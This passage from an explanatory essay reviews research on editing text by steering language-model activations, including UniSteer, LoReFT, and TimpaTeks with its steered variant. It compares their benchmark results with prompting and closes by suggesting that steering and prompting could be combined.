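a′ = F(τ→1, target) ∘ F(1→τ, source) (a)

F follows the predicted velocities between the two times, and the operation on the right is applied first. If the two descriptions were the same, the state would return to its starting point, apart from numerical error, so the difference between the descriptions determines the edit. EdiText's coarse edit has a similar structure, but it acts on a representation of a finished text and adds random noise instead of running the process backward.

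Shi and colleagues trained a separate flow for each of three chat models, using about 270,000 examples. These are the results for the largest, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Persona trait (0–100) | TruthfulQA | AxBench (0–2) | All of up to ten constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.1 | 85.9% | 0.00 | 10.4% |
| Mean difference | 80.7 | 81.5% | 0.11 | 10.0% |
| LoReFT | 42.8 | 84.0% | 0.60 | 8.8% |
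| UniSteer | 81.8 | 90.8% | 0.68 | 13.1% |

The persona test measures how strongly the answers show a trait such as sycophancy, and TruthfulQA counts answers that are both truthful and informative. The persona average excludes answers below a minimum level of coherence, so incoherent answers don't lower a method's score on that test. On the AxBench concepts, UniSteer beat the mean difference by a wide margin and LoReFT by a much smaller one. But on the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, LoReFT scored higher than UniSteer, 0.42 to 0.36.

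The last column is the most informative for editing because the prompt already lists the constraints, so the row without steering is a prompting baseline. UniSteer raised the share of answers that met every constraint a program could check by 2.6 percentage points. With up to five constraints, the share was 21.5% with or without steering. Gains on the smaller models were between 1 and 2 points. Shi and colleagues didn't include a prompting baseline for the persona or AxBench tests, so their large gains there don't show that steering works better than prompting.

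The flow changed tokens differently depending on their position, which a fixed vector added to every token can't do. When the description required a particular opening, the flow's changes to the first tokens were more similar to the mean-difference direction for that requirement than its changes to later tokens were. Editing needs this selectivity because changing the greeting in an email shouldn't affect the invoice number at the end.

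The method's main practical advantage is that a new description doesn't require a new vector. But Shi and colleagues chose training data that covered every kind of attribute they tested, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the method works on other kinds. They also tuned the settings separately for each model and benchmark, and haven't tested long texts, conversations with many turns or complex reasoning.

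### TimpaTeks and its steered variant

Among these recent comparisons, only the one by Diandaru and colleagues has a model change a finished text. Their method, TimpaTeks, regenerates only the words that fit the target badly. They built it around LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters.

To find those words, a second language model reads the source under a neutral prompt and under a prompt for the target, such as "You are a harsh movie critic". For each word w, the method calculates the change in log-probability:

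Δ_w = log p(w | target) − log p(w | neutral)

It then masks the word with probability

p_w = tanh(max(0, −Δ_w − 0.1) / 0.5)

If the target prompt halves the probability of "amazing", Δ is −0.69 and the word has an 83% chance of being masked. A word that becomes 20% less likely has a 24% chance of being masked, and a word that becomes more likely is not masked. LLaDA fills in the masked words using the target prompt and the words on both sides.

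In one example, a reviewer likes that a film kept its Shakespearean language and recommends it "for some senseless fun". In the negative version, the reviewer hates how the film used "the music and the language" and doesn't recommend it "except for senseless fun". The edit keeps much of the wording, but it removes the reference to Shakespeare and adds one to music. The method can't guarantee that it masks the right words.

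Diandaru and colleagues also built a steered variant, TimpaSteer. It chooses which tokens to mask by comparing each token's state with a mean-difference direction, then adds that direction to the states of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, while LLaDA fills the gaps under a neutral prompt. LLaDA can see much of the source text as it does this, whereas systems like Bottleneck T5 decode from one edited embedding, so TimpaSteer's failures don't necessarily apply to them.

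The hardest task started with 100 short technical explanations. Each method rewrote every explanation for a five-year-old, a high-school student and a reader with a PhD. A language model then ranked the three versions, shown in random order, from simplest to most advanced. The ordering error is the average distance between a version's rank and its intended rank. Random ranking would give an error of 0.89.

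| Method | Ordering error |
|---|---|
| LLaDA, told to rewrite the text | 0.084 |
| TimpaTeks, masking every word below the threshold | 0.282 |
| TimpaTeks, masking random words | 0.664 |
| TimpaSteer, masking every word below its threshold | 0.924 |

The steered variant did no better than chance. It had the best average quality score, but 43% of its outputs were exact copies of the source, which score well on quality without making the requested change. The random masks replaced 51% of the tokens and the targeted masks 57%, so TimpaTeks's gain came mainly from choosing the right words to replace.

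The steered variant, TimpaSteer, probably didn't fail for lack of tuning, since Diandaru and colleagues tried 250 configurations of it across their tasks and only 16 of TimpaTeks, though they used just ten validation examples. TimpaSteer replaces the methods for both choosing and rewriting words, so it is unclear from the experiment which part failed. Diandaru and colleagues suggest that audience level may not correspond to a single clear direction.

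Inspection of individual outputs suggests that TimpaTeks and TimpaSteer fail in different ways. Of 100 TimpaTeks failures on sentiment and on turning dogs into cats, 92 kept too much of the source, for example by leaving a cat guiding its blind owner. The remaining eight changed the meaning in other ways. Of 100 TimpaSteer outputs on the audience task, 74 changed facts or lost content. An exact copy does neither, so at most 26 of these outputs were copies, a smaller share than in the setting where 43% were. The two inspections used different tasks and selection rules, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

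### TimpaTeks against prompted models

Diandaru and colleagues also asked two ordinary language models to rewrite the same texts, Qwen3.5 9B and OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, they count statistically significant wins against seven methods based on LLaDA, namely a plain instruction, three versions of TimpaTeks and three of TimpaSteer:

| Task | Wins on target success | Wins on faithfulness | Wins on structure |
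|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentiment | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Cats and dogs | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Audience level | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

For audience level, target success means the ordering judged by the language model. The zeros for faithfulness come at least partly from the scoring rules rather than from a weakness of prompting. A rewrite gets the lowest mark if it contradicts or replaces the source's central meaning. Reversing a movie review's sentiment requires contradicting that meaning, so a failed edit can score higher on faithfulness than a successful one.

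Audience level is a fairer test of faithfulness, because the facts should stay the same for every reader. GPT-6 Astra beat all seven methods on this task. TimpaTeks came close on factual accuracy and structure, even though it uses LLaDA, which Diandaru and colleagues acknowledge is a far less capable model in general. Because of that gap, GPT-6 Astra's lead doesn't isolate the effect of prompting. Giving LLaDA a plain instruction is a better comparison, because it uses the same model as TimpaTeks. The plain instruction achieved the requested change more reliably on all three tasks, but it lost more of the source's meaning on movie reviews.

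### What internal control could add to prompting

On this evidence, someone who wants a paragraph rewritten should ask a good language model to do it. Steering along internal directions may still be useful for things that are awkward to do with a prompt.

Directions can also be used to measure concepts in text. In AxBench, the mean difference detected concepts slightly better than a prompted judge, and it needs only a dot product for each token. A program could ask a language model for ten gloomier versions of a paragraph, project each version's activations onto a "gloomy" direction, and return the version whose projection is closest to a chosen value. The prompt would be used to preserve names and facts, and the direction would provide the numerical scale that "slightly gloomier" lacks. A separate judge would have to score the result.

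Steering may also be useful for small models, which Linus Lee had in mind when he preferred a dial to a prompt. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, LoReFT matched prompting, and the best single learned vector scored 0.63, compared with 0.70 for a prompt. Steering also takes up no room in the prompt. Newer small models may follow instructions well enough to remove most of the advantage of steering them.

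Researchers can also use steering to test a feature's label. If a feature is labeled "baseball" and increasing its value makes the model write about baseball, the label reflects more than a coincidence in the texts used to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen consider this a better reason to study feature steering than its practical use. The test can succeed even if some outputs are bad, as long as the feature has the predicted effect more often than a suitable control.

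The most promising way to edit text may be to combine prompting with steering. We could put the guesthouse review in the prompt, ask for a faithful rewrite, and add a "negative" vector at several strengths while the model writes. The model could still copy Ruth's name and the £9 breakfast from the prompt, and the vector's strength, α, might control how severe the complaints become. We would compare the results with those from the same prompt without the vector, asking instead for a "slightly more negative" or "much more negative" rewrite. None of these studies ran that test on an ordinary language model, so we don't know whether the vector would give finer control than the words.
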